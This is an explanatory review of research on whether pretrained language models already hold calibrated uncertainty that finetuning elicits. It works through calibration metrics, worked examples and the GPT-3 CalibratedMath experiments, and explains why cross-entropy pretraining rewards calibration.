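# Do pretrained language models already contain calibrated uncertainty that finetuning only elicits?

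## What does it mean to say that a model already contains calibrated uncertainty?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It includes finetuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. The chatbots that most people use have gone through both stages.

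Pretraining doesn't directly reward a model for stating how likely its answers are to be right. If a prompt shows a base model an arithmetic question, its answer and then the word "confidence", the model will fill in a percentage, but that percentage often has little to do with whether the answer is correct. A modest amount of finetuning can make these percentages much better calibrated. So can few-shot prompting, which puts a few dozen worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

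In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) proposed that OpenAI's GPT-3 already had internal features that tracked its uncertainty, and that finetuning taught it to express them. This is the elicitation hypothesis. It is a special case of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that models learn most of what they know in pretraining and that post-training only elicits it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) set out to make the broader hypothesis precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

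Whether the elicitation hypothesis is true depends a good deal on what "calibrated" and "already contains" mean, and both are slipperier than they look.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives each of its answers a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers with 0.7 confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to doubt.

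That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Psychologists distinguish the same two properties when they study how well people judge their own performance. They call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", according to *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026).

Three measures come up throughout this literature. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

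$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $n_b$ the number in bin $b$. The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries more confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half:

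$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all doesn't change it.

Two imaginary models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A gives every answer 60% confidence. Model B gives 95% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 85% to the other 50, of which 15 are right.

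| | Confidence levels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 95% and 85% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Model B, relabelled | 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. Model B has a poor ECE of 30 points, the average of a 5-point error at its upper confidence level and a 55-point error at its lower one, but its AUROC is about 0.81. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 1,950/2,400.

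The last row of the table shows model B after replacing its "95%" label with "90%" and its "85%" label with "30%". ECE falls to zero and the Brier score halves, but AUROC does not change because the answers stay in the same order. Model B already had a useful signal, but on the wrong scale. No relabelling can do the same for model A, because it has only one label.

An old result from weather forecasting, the Murphy decomposition, shows where the improvement comes from. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

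$$\mathrm{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution is how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, so it is 0.24 for both models. Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B scores about 0.15 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.30, and relabelling removes the reliability term, which lowers its score to about 0.15.

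Real models can show the same trade-off. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the confidence that Qwen2.5 models wrote out with the agreement among ten sampled answers, on the same 842 questions. Written confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement among samples had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Written confidence had a low ECE for much the same reason as model A, because it stayed close to the average accuracy. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

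The relabelling needs answers marked right or wrong, since nobody could work out that "85%" should read "30%" without checking some of them. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) does this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from raw to corrected confidence on a held-out set of questions and never reverses the order of two answers. The corrected scale is also specific to the questions used to fit it. Suppose model B moves to a harder set, where 35 of the 50 answers at its upper level are right and 5 of the 50 at its lower level. The labels "90%" and "30%" are now 20 points too high, so ECE rises to 0.20, while AUROC stays at 0.81.

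### Four places where uncertainty might sit

**Token probabilities.** These come for free, because outputting them is what a language model does. For an answer $y$ of several tokens to a question $x$, one multiplies them together:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

However, this is the probability of a particular string. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer and split the probability between them, so each can score low even when the model puts almost no probability on any other city. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) makes the related point that using ECE means treating a score as the probability of being correct, which a token score need not be.

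Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because one letter stands for the whole answer. Asking the model a second question about its answer also avoids it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability of the "true" option, which they called P(True).

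**The spread of sampled answers.** A model can answer the same question many times, choosing each token with some randomness. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups these samples by meaning and defines semantic confidence as the share in the largest group. If seven of ten samples mean "Paris", the semantic confidence is 70%.

A close relative, for multiple-choice questions, is output consistency. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, define it as

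$$\mathrm{Con}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, a measure of how spread out they are. A model that puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others has a consistency of about 0.88. It has the same consistency whether the 97% went to the right option or to a wrong one. Spread is a good guide to correctness only so far as a model's firm answers tend to be its right ones.

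**Activations** are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input text and output probabilities. Researchers usually look for information in them with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They fit the weights on answers already marked right or wrong, then test the probe on new ones. The signal may be present in the activations even if it never reaches the output. But the probe has learned from marked answers, so some of what it predicts may come from its own training.

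Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network and finetuned the whole model, rather than just training a probe, to predict, before it answered a question, whether its answer would be right. They call the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know".

**Verbalized confidence** is whatever the model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is, such as "61%" or "fairly confident". Ordinary users see only this one of the four. Pretraining should also do the least to calibrate it, because internet text records how sure people were about their own claims. Lin and colleagues note that GPT-3 beats most people on a computer security quiz but does much worse than people at short multiplications, so copying human confidence would make it miscalibrated.

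These signals can disagree within one model. Ghosh and colleagues tested four post-trained models and one base model. Across these models, written confidence had almost no correlation with either the probes or the agreement among samples (0.09). Two ways of asking for written confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five verbal labels, gave scores that correlated at only 0.13.

So a before-and-after comparison can mislead if it measures confidence in one place before finetuning and in another place after. Yax and colleagues found that confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy before finetuning and 0.73 after it, but the first figure comes from the model's words and the second from a trained probe. They acknowledge this, and it does little harm for their purposes. It matters a lot for the elicitation hypothesis, because some of the gain may come from measuring a different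 part of the same model rather than from finetuning it.

### What "already contains" can mean

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish finetuning that elicits an ability from finetuning that teaches one. Eliciting makes structure already in the model easier to access, while teaching adds structure the model lacked. They also point out that a model can have the same score before finetuning in either case, since an ability it has but does not show looks just like one it lacks. A base model's poor verbalized confidence therefore does not show whether the model contains calibrated uncertainty.

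The claim that a model already contains calibrated uncertainty is meaningful only if there is a limit on how much computation can be used to read that uncertainty out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite work showing that a model's activations preserve all the information in the input text. A large enough second network could therefore recover the question from those activations and work out from scratch how hard it is. The second network would have produced that estimate itself, so we wouldn't say that the first model had contained it.

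A linear probe is one such limit, because a weighted sum cannot compute much by itself. Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer another. They define the complexity $C(T_\delta)$ of a task $T$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches performance $\delta$ on it. The information that a model with weights $\theta$ contains about the task is then the length that access to the model saves:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

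They apply this to mathematics, translation and instruction following rather than to confidence, but it fits the example of models A and B well. A table with two rows is enough of a program to make model B's raw confidences calibrated and useful. No table can do this for model A's, so the program would have to estimate from each question how likely the answer is to be right.

The length of the shortest program can't be computed, so in practice one can only find a short program and conclude that the complexity is no greater than its length. Finding a simple way to read out good confidence estimates therefore shows that the information was easily accessible, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has tried the right method.

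### Three versions of the hypothesis

The **weak version** is that something in the base model predicts its errors better than chance. If so, a probe on the model's activations, or a score computed from its token probabilities, should reach an AUROC above 0.5 on held-out questions.

A probe can predict a model's errors from its activations even if the model contains nothing that deserves to be called uncertainty. For example, if a model is bad at multiplication and its activations show which questions are multiplications, the probe can predict errors by recognizing those questions. Results from Ghosh and colleagues suggest a similar problem. Their probes predicted, before the model answered, whether its sampled answers would disagree. On questions of factual recall, the probes did well from the first few layers of the network. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, a simple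 classifier that saw only which words the question contained did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe's signal first appeared.

The **middle version** adds that the base model's signal already ranks answers about as well as the finetuned model will, and that finetuning maps this signal to a probability scale and trains the model to report the result. Model B before and after relabelling is an example. If this version is right, finetuning will cut ECE sharply and leave AUROC close to that of the best signal available from the base model beforehand. Few examples should be enough, because the model has little to learn. The ranking should hold up better than the scale on new subjects, as it did when model B was given harder questions.

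On this view, finetuning on marked answers still adds something from outside the model. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes calibration training from its own method, which trains a model to put into words the uncertainty its outputs already imply, without information about which answers are correct. Calibration training does use that information, and the paper argues that this adds new knowledge of the task. For the middle version to hold, the added knowledge has to be small, closer to model B's two new labels than to a list of subjects the model is bad at.

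In the **strong version** of the claim, the signal is already on the right scale and only the output format is missing. Confidence computed from the base model should therefore have a low ECE without using any answers marked right or wrong, and fitting a correction curve should change almost nothing. Examples that teach only the format should work about as well as examples that also contain information about which answers were right.

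The strong version can be true of a model's sampled answers but false of what is inside the network. Nakkiran and colleagues report that base models are well calibrated on many question sets when confidence means semantic confidence, which is good evidence for the strong version for sampled answers. But someone outside the model has to compute that confidence by drawing samples, sorting them by meaning and counting them. The result doesn't show whether the same number is available inside the network, where finetuning could connect it to words.

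### The rival view

Finetuning may use the marked answers to build a new predictor of question difficulty rather than uncover the model's own uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results, noting that a model trained to predict P(IK) could be learning how hard questions are in general rather than whether it can answer them itself.

The rival view is compatible with the weak version, because a difficulty predictor needs inputs, and a base model's activations contain plenty of information about a question's subject and wording. It differs from the middle version on what those activations contain. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's activations as having a public part, features of the question that any model could pick up, and a private part, such as whether this model's attempt to recall a fact succeeded. On the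 rival view, the difficulty predictor uses only the public part.

If so, discrimination should keep improving as more marked answers are added and they cover more subjects, and it should end up well above anything readable from the base model. It should be good on questions like the training questions but drop on others, whereas under the middle version the ranking should hold on those too. The finetuned model should also miss its own errors on questions that look easy and that most models get right.

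If difficulty is all there is to learn, it should also matter little which model makes the predictions. A different model of similar strength, trained on the same record of right and wrong answers, should predict a model's errors as well as that model does itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption and reasons that a model with private knowledge of its own correctness should have an advantage in predicting it.

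Both accounts could be partly true of the same model. Yax and colleagues finetuned ten models to predict their own accuracy and found that the trained confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training set, but tracked output consistency on questions further away. Such a model would look like the rival's difficulty predictor if tested mostly on familiar subjects, and like model B if tested on distant ones.

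## What did the GPT-3 experiments behind the hypothesis show?

The elicitation hypothesis grew out of work on one model, GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Early users noticed that it answered absurd questions as readily as sensible ones, and some tried to fix this with a better prompt alone.

In *GPT-3 Nonfiction* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 a prompt that put a confidence label, such as "highly likely" or "remote", in front of each answer. Lin and colleagues cite these trials as an earlier demonstration that GPT-3 could express uncertainty in words on simple trivia questions like those in the prompt.

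A related trial, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, prompted GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions. GPT-3 did so for 14 of 15 nonsense questions and treated 29 of 36 sensible ones as sensible. But it also picked up accidental cues. In an early version of the prompt, every question starting with "How" was nonsense, and GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" until the prompt included some ordinary "How" questions. It also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", probably because a nonsense example mentioned Hawaii and rainbows. So a few examples can bring out something useful the model already has, but they can also teach it a superficial rule, and the two are easy to confuse.

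### An arithmetic test of confidence

Lin and colleagues wanted a test that GPT-3 couldn't pass by copying human confidence. They chose arithmetic, where GPT-3's mistakes differ from people's, and built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 tasks with questions generated by a program. Most tasks have several sub-tasks, which differ in the number of digits and in how the numbers are written. Some sub-tasks are much harder for GPT-3 than others.

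The tasks fall into three groups. Add-subtract has seven tasks, including addition, subtraction, rounding and continuing a sequence. Multiply-divide has eight, including remainders, percentages and fractions. The six Multi-answer tasks have more than one right answer, for example "Name any prime number smaller than 100".

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on Add-subtract questions, then tested it on Multi-answer and Multiply-divide questions. Its median accuracy was 21% on Add-subtract and 65% on Multi-answer, so a model that had only learned to state low confidence would do badly on Multi-answer. GPT-3 was somewhat less accurate on Multiply-divide than on Add-subtract. Smaller models were unsuitable for the experiment because they got so many questions wrong that always stating 0% confidence would have been fairly well calibrated.

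GPT-3 answered each question without any examples in the prompt, and these answers stayed fixed throughout. Only the confidence changed. Lin and colleagues compared three ways of getting it:

- **Verbalized probability** is their term for verbalized confidence. After finetuning, GPT-3 writes a number or a word after its answer.
- **The answer logit** is the normalized probability that GPT-3 gave to the answer it produced. It needs no training.
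- **The indirect logit** is the probability of the word "True" after the question, the answer and the prompt "True/false:". Lin and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 to predict this word, which makes it a trained relative of P(True).

They also included a constant baseline, which gives every answer the same confidence, whichever value did best on the training set.

The experiments used two scores, both in percentage points, with lower being better. MSE, or mean squared error, is the Brier score. MAD, or mean absolute deviation, is a version of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of answers.

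### What GPT-3 learned from

For the indirect logit, the training labels recorded whether each answer was right. The labels for verbalized confidence didn't. For each Add-subtract sub-task, Lin and colleagues took 100 questions, found the share that GPT-3 got right, and used that share as the label for all 100 answers:

$$\hat p_T=\frac{\text{right answers in sub-task } T}{\text{questions sampled from } T}$$

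If GPT-3 got 19 of the 100 right, every answer got the label "19%", including the 19 correct ones. One of the paper's sample prompts correctly rounds 57,368 to the nearest 100, giving 57,400, but shows only 19% confidence. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

A more principled method would have used reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. Hilton explained in TechTalks' *Can GPT-3 be honest when it speaks nonsense?* (2022) that optimizing such a rule gives a model an incentive to represent its true uncertainty. The indirect logit optimizes such a rule, but supervised finetuning on sub-task averages was easier to run through OpenAI's programming interface.

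The choice matters for the elicitation hypothesis because the labels look a lot like what the rival view says finetuning supplies, a record of which questions are hard. Add-subtract has 109 sub-tasks, so the labels amount to a list of 109 kinds of question with GPT-3's average score on each. But neither test group contains any of these sub-tasks, so GPT-3 couldn't do well by memorizing the list. It had to extend the pattern to new kinds of question somehow.

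One result hints that GPT-3 could also tell right answers from wrong ones within a sub-task. Lin and colleagues stopped training after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples. After that, GPT-3's confidence kept moving closer to the labels, but its MSE against the actual outcomes on the training set flattened or rose. They explain this with a sub-task where GPT-3 gets one of two answers right. If it gives 100% to the right answer and 0% to the wrong one, its MSE is zero, and training it towards the label of 50% can only raise the MSE.

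This explanation assumes that GPT-3 had some information about individual answers, beyond the type of question. If it did, that would be good evidence that it wasn't only predicting difficulty. But the paper doesn't measure this, since MSE and MAD both pool answers from all the sub-tasks.

### The scores

The table combines results from the paper's main comparison and from its tests of rival explanations. The last row is calculated from the constant baseline's scores.

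| Method | Where in the paper | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized numbers | Main results | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer logit | Main results | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | Main results | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant baseline | Main results | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Verbalized words | Rival explanations | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
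| Hand-made features | Rival explanations | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe | Rival explanations | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Test accuracy given to every answer | Calculated | 24.4 | 0 | 14.6 | 0 |

Verbalized confidence has two rows because Lin and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 to give it in two formats, numbers and words. The main results use numbers, while the tests of rival explanations use words. The paper labels the row for words only "verbalized probability", so the same method seems to have two different scores. A table in the appendix clears this up by listing both formats side by side.

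The "words" were five first names, such as "john" and "sam", which worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". So the results with words can't come from what GPT-3 learned in pretraining about how people use "high" and "low".

On Multi-answer, verbalized numbers have the lowest MSE in the main results, at 22.0 against at least 33.7 for everything else. On Multiply-divide they come last, behind even the constant baseline, which ignores the question but has a slightly lower MSE (15.3 against 15.5) and less than half the MAD (8.5 against 19.0). Lin and colleagues describe the MSE as matching the baseline, and point out that a constant should do well here because Multiply-divide is about as hard as Add-subtract. That's fair, but it also means that the Multiply-divide score for verbalized numbers is no evidence of useful confidence. Verbalized words have a lower MSE there,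 at 12.7, but their MAD is still worse than the baseline's.

The constant baseline's scores are enough to work out how accurate GPT-3 was on each test group. If the baseline gives every answer confidence $c$ and the accuracy is $a$, then

$$\mathrm{MAD}=|a-c|,\qquad \mathrm{MSE}=a(1-a)+(a-c)^2$$

Subtracting the square of MAD from MSE leaves $a(1-a)$, which is 24.4 points for Multi-answer and 14.6 for Multiply-divide. The corresponding accuracies are about 58% and 18%, and the constant is about 26%. (These are averages over answers, so they differ from the medians above.)

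The same two figures are the MSE from knowing the test accuracy in advance and using it as the confidence for every answer. Verbalized numbers beat this baseline only on Multi-answer, and verbalized words beat it only on Multiply-divide.

A method can score worse than a constant and still have useful signal. Model B in the earlier example had a worse Brier score than model A only because its labels were on the wrong scale. Shifting all the confidences in each bin so that their average matched the bin's accuracy would lower MSE by the average squared gap, which is at least the square of MAD. On Multi-answer, this would bring the indirect logit's MSE down from 33.7 to 19.0 or lower, and that of verbalized numbers from 22.0 to 19.3 or lower. The large lead of verbalized numbers over the indirect logit could therefore be entirely due to scale. The published scores don't show which of them better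 separates right answers from wrong ones.

Still, GPT-3's confidence moved closer to the right scale on unfamiliar questions, which is probably the best result in the paper for the hypothesis. The average confidence on a test group can't differ from the accuracy by more than MAD, so verbalized numbers must have averaged at least 41% on Multi-answer, compared with about 26% in the training labels. GPT-3 had seen no labels for these questions, and it correctly became more confident on them. But a general sense of which questions are hard would have the same effect, because "Name any number smaller than 621" looks easy to anyone.

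Lin and colleagues also swapped the training set, finetuning on Multiply-divide and testing on the other two groups. Verbalized confidence generalized well to Add-subtract, with an MSE of 17.0 for numbers and 16.4 for words, against 20.1 for the constant baseline. But on Multi-answer, the MSE for numbers rose from 22.0 under the original training set to 36.3, and their MAD of 40.7 was slightly worse than the baseline's 39.5. Words did better, with an MSE of 30.5 and a MAD of 30.2.

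Lin and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-3 gets most Multiply-divide questions wrong, so the training labels contained hardly any confidences above 50%. They also suspect that finetuned GPT-3 only writes exact percentages that appeared in its training data, which may account for part of the failure. Even so, the result is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, because the scale of GPT-3's confidence depended heavily on which questions it was trained on.

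### The argument for latent features

Lin and colleagues call the features they hypothesize finetuning drew on "latent" because those features did not make GPT-3's stated confidence calibrated before finetuning. They called the evidence for these features tentative, and in slides for a talk about the paper, they answered "Maybe" to the question of whether the finetuned model relies on features from pretraining. The four parts of their argument vary a good deal in strength.

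Few-shot prompting gives the most direct evidence about the base model because it doesn't change its weights. For each test question, Lin and colleagues put between 1 and 50 random Add-subtract examples in the prompt, each with its confidence label. They drew new examples each time because GPT-3 tended to copy the last confidence in the prompt if the set stayed fixed. With few examples, its confidence was visibly uncalibrated. Calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to that of the finetuned model, which had trained on more than 2,500.

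Fifty examples cover very little of CalibratedMath. Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 would have difficulty learning new features from so few examples and applying them successfully to new kinds of question. More likely, the examples helped it find features it already had.

The comparison is a little generous to few-shot prompting. Lin and colleagues scored the finetuned model on the confidence it wrote, but for the few-shot runs they averaged the values of the five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by probability. A model split evenly between "high" (70%) and "medium" (50%) would be scored as 60% confident, although it could never write that. For finetuned verbalized numbers, averaging only improves the MSE on Multi-answer from 22.0 to 21.5, but Lin and colleagues say it makes more difference when there are few examples. So the few-shot result partly reflects GPT-3's token probabilities,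 and doesn't show that its written confidence would be as good.

The fifty labels also contain more information than it seems, because each one summarizes GPT-3's results on 100 questions. Fifty random draws from 109 sub-tasks would include about 40 different ones, so the prompt covers over a third of the sub-tasks GPT-3 saw in finetuning. Coming close to the finetuned model on Multiply-divide isn't much of an achievement, since always predicting the training average matches its MSE.

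None of this explains how GPT-3 became more confident on Multi-answer, where the training average is far too low. Lin and colleagues are probably right that it did so using existing features. But those features could represent the question's difficulty rather than GPT-3's own uncertainty, and few-shot prompting can draw on either. Later few-shot experiments on other models and subjects provide evidence about how general the effect is.

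**GPT-3 isn't just repeating its answer logits.** If finetuning had taught GPT-3 to write down the probability it gave to its answer, its verbalized confidence should score about the same as the answer logit. Lin and colleagues doubt that it did, because verbalized confidence scores much better on Multi-answer, and the two methods' scores are only moderately correlated across the Multiply-divide sub-tasks.

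The comparison on Multi-answer isn't a fair test of how much information the logits contain. "Name any number smaller than 621" has hundreds of right answers, and GPT-3 has to divide its probability among them, so each gets a low probability even if GPT-3 is practically certain to give a right answer. Different wordings of a single answer, such as "Paris", split the probability in the same way.

The correlation is also weak evidence, because it compares the two methods' MSE on each sub-task rather than their confidences, and MSE depends on the scale of the confidences as well as their order. It would have been more informative to test whether verbalized confidence helps predict correctness once the answer logit is known.

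The conclusion is still right, but the reason is a problem for the hypothesis. GPT-3 would have done better on two of the tests if it had simply copied out its logits. On Multiply-divide, where most questions have a single right answer, the untrained answer logit has the best MSE of any method, at 10.4, compared with 15.5 for verbalized numbers and 12.7 for words. It also has the best MSE on Add-subtract in the swapped experiment, at 15.5, compared with 17.0 for numbers and 16.4 for words.

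So base GPT-3 had a good confidence signal on these questions, which supports the weak version of the hypothesis. Its MAD of only 9.4 on Multiply-divide also gives some support to the strong version. But the finetuned model did not express that signal in words. The middle version predicts that the finetuned model will rank answers about as well as the best signal in the base model. The paper doesn't report rankings, but its MSE scores on single-answer questions give no reason to think the finetuned model did so.

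Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had only learned a rule like "more digits, less confidence". They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, on the same labels as GPT-3. Its features were the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It did worse than verbalized words on both test groups.

On Multi-answer the difference in MSE is tiny, 29.7 against 29.0, and the paper gives no error bars for it. Switching between verbalized words and numbers changes the MSE by ten times as much. Verbalized words have a clearly better MAD on Multi-answer (24.0 against 31.2), and on Multiply-divide they clearly beat the simple rule on both MSE and MAD. Verbalized numbers easily beat the rule on Multi-answer, but on Multiply-divide their MSE is only 2.2 points better and their MAD is slightly worse, so neither format clearly beats the rule on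 both test groups.

The regression was also a weak baseline. One of its three kinds of feature was the operation, and the test groups consist of operations that were absent from its training data. It therefore had no basis for predicting that naming a number below 621 is easier than dividing 515 by 8. GPT-3 could have predicted this from the vast amount of text it was trained on, without any access to its own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues conclude that these particular features can't fully explain the results, but GPT-3 may still have used a much better predictor of difficulty, as the rival view proposes.

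**A probe can predict which answers are right.** Lin and colleagues also looked for the latent features directly. They used OpenAI's Embeddings API to turn each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and trained a linear probe to predict from the embedding whether the answer was right. On Multiply-divide the probe had an MSE of 14.0, better than the constant baseline's 15.3. When they projected the embeddings into two dimensions, right and wrong answers were reasonably well separated.

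The improvement over the baseline is small. Someone who knew the accuracy on Multiply-divide and gave it as the confidence for every answer would score 14.6, only 0.6 points worse than the probe. On Multi-answer, the probe scores 31.2, worse than the 29.7 of the hand-made features, which is strange if the embeddings contain the information that made GPT-3's confidence generalize. Lin and colleagues also trained the projection used for the two-dimensional picture, and right and wrong answers became easier to separate as that training went on, so the picture doesn't show the embeddings' structure unaltered.

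The embeddings also came from a GPT-3 model finetuned for semantic similarity (judging how close two texts are in meaning), not from the pretrained model. Lin and colleagues expected the pretrained model to give similar results but did not check. More importantly, the embedding model did not answer the questions. Its input was a question together with an answer that another model had written. A probe on its embeddings can show that the text contains clues about whether the answer is right, but not that GPT-3 had any information about its own reliability while answering. Later probing work examines the internals of the model that answers the questions.

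### Calibration and honesty

Lin and colleagues were interested in calibration partly because they saw it as evidence of honesty. They define an honest model as one that can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. A model with well-calibrated confidence could still be dishonest in this sense if it were imitating a well-calibrated person whose beliefs differ from its own. They thought such imitation unlikely if GPT-3's confidence stayed calibrated on diverse questions, and arithmetic makes imitation harder because no person makes the same mistakes as GPT-3.

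But a model can be calibrated without imitating a person or reporting an internal state. It could estimate how hard each type of question is and report that. The training labels encouraged this because they were sub-task averages, and in some cases they discouraged honesty as Lin and colleagues define it. If GPT-3 represented internally that "10 × 10 = 100" was certainly right, an honest report would be close to 100%, but training on these averages would push its report towards the low figure for two-digit multiplications in general.

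The experiments also used only short arithmetic problems in the same format, and Lin and colleagues suggested trying other subjects, such as history and biology, and other models. Good calibration across many subjects would make it harder to explain GPT-3's confidence by a few rules about arithmetic. But GPT-3 could still be relying on broad knowledge of which questions are hard, so calling its confidence honest already assumes that the elicitation hypothesis is true.

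## Why would learning to predict text produce calibrated probabilities, and does it?

In the GPT-3 experiments, the probabilities that the model gave its own answers before any finetuning had the lowest error of any method on multiplication and division. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but the score minimized in that training, called the loss function, also rewards calibration.

### What the loss rewards

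Developers pretrain language models with cross-entropy loss. For each token of the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

$$\ell=-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

Giving the actual next token a probability of 90% costs 0.11, while giving it 1% costs 4.6.

Suppose that in many places a model gives its favourite next token a probability of 70%, but that token comes next only 60% of the time. If there is one alternative, the average loss in those places is

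$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, the lowest possible. At 50%, the loss is 0.693, so this overconfident model does slightly worse than one that treats the choice as a coin toss. At 90%, the loss is 0.984. With several alternatives, lowering the top choice's probability to 60% and raising the others in proportion reduces the loss by the same 0.023.

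This is the same kind of correction as relabelling model B in the earlier example, but nobody has to mark answers because the text contains the actual next token.

The loss also rewards discrimination, often more than it rewards calibration. Model A, which gave 60% to every answer, has an average loss of 0.673. The relabelled model B is equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but its loss is 0.468 because it separates its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for developing signals of when its predictions will fail, as well as for calibrating them.

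Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general version of the calibration argument. Take the set $A$ of all strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is 1. If $\hat p(A)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole set and $p(A)$ is the set's actual share of the training distribution, the loss becomes

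$$\mathcal L(s)=\mathcal L(1)-p(A)\log s+\log\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

The slope of the loss at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. Unless the two terms are equal, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss. A model that has reached a local minimum and is flexible enough to make such changes must therefore be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues point out that this is a weak form of calibration because it involves only a single threshold, while ECE measures calibration across all confidence levels.

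The argument also applies to predicting what text says, not to judging what is true. If most pages that mention a myth repeat it, a model lowers its loss by giving the myth a high probability. Calibration about facts follows only where the text is mostly right and the questions are reasonably like those in the text.

### Multiple-choice and true/false questions

The loss argument is easiest to test on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the next token is also the probability of an answer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. They also used four other question sets, which covered academic subjects, common misconceptions, long passages and logic. Each prompt labeled the options with letters, and the researchers measured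 the probability the model assigned to each letter.

The largest models were well calibrated, even on the logic questions, which were hard for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also improved when the prompt included five worked examples. But within BIG-Bench, the models weren't noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate.

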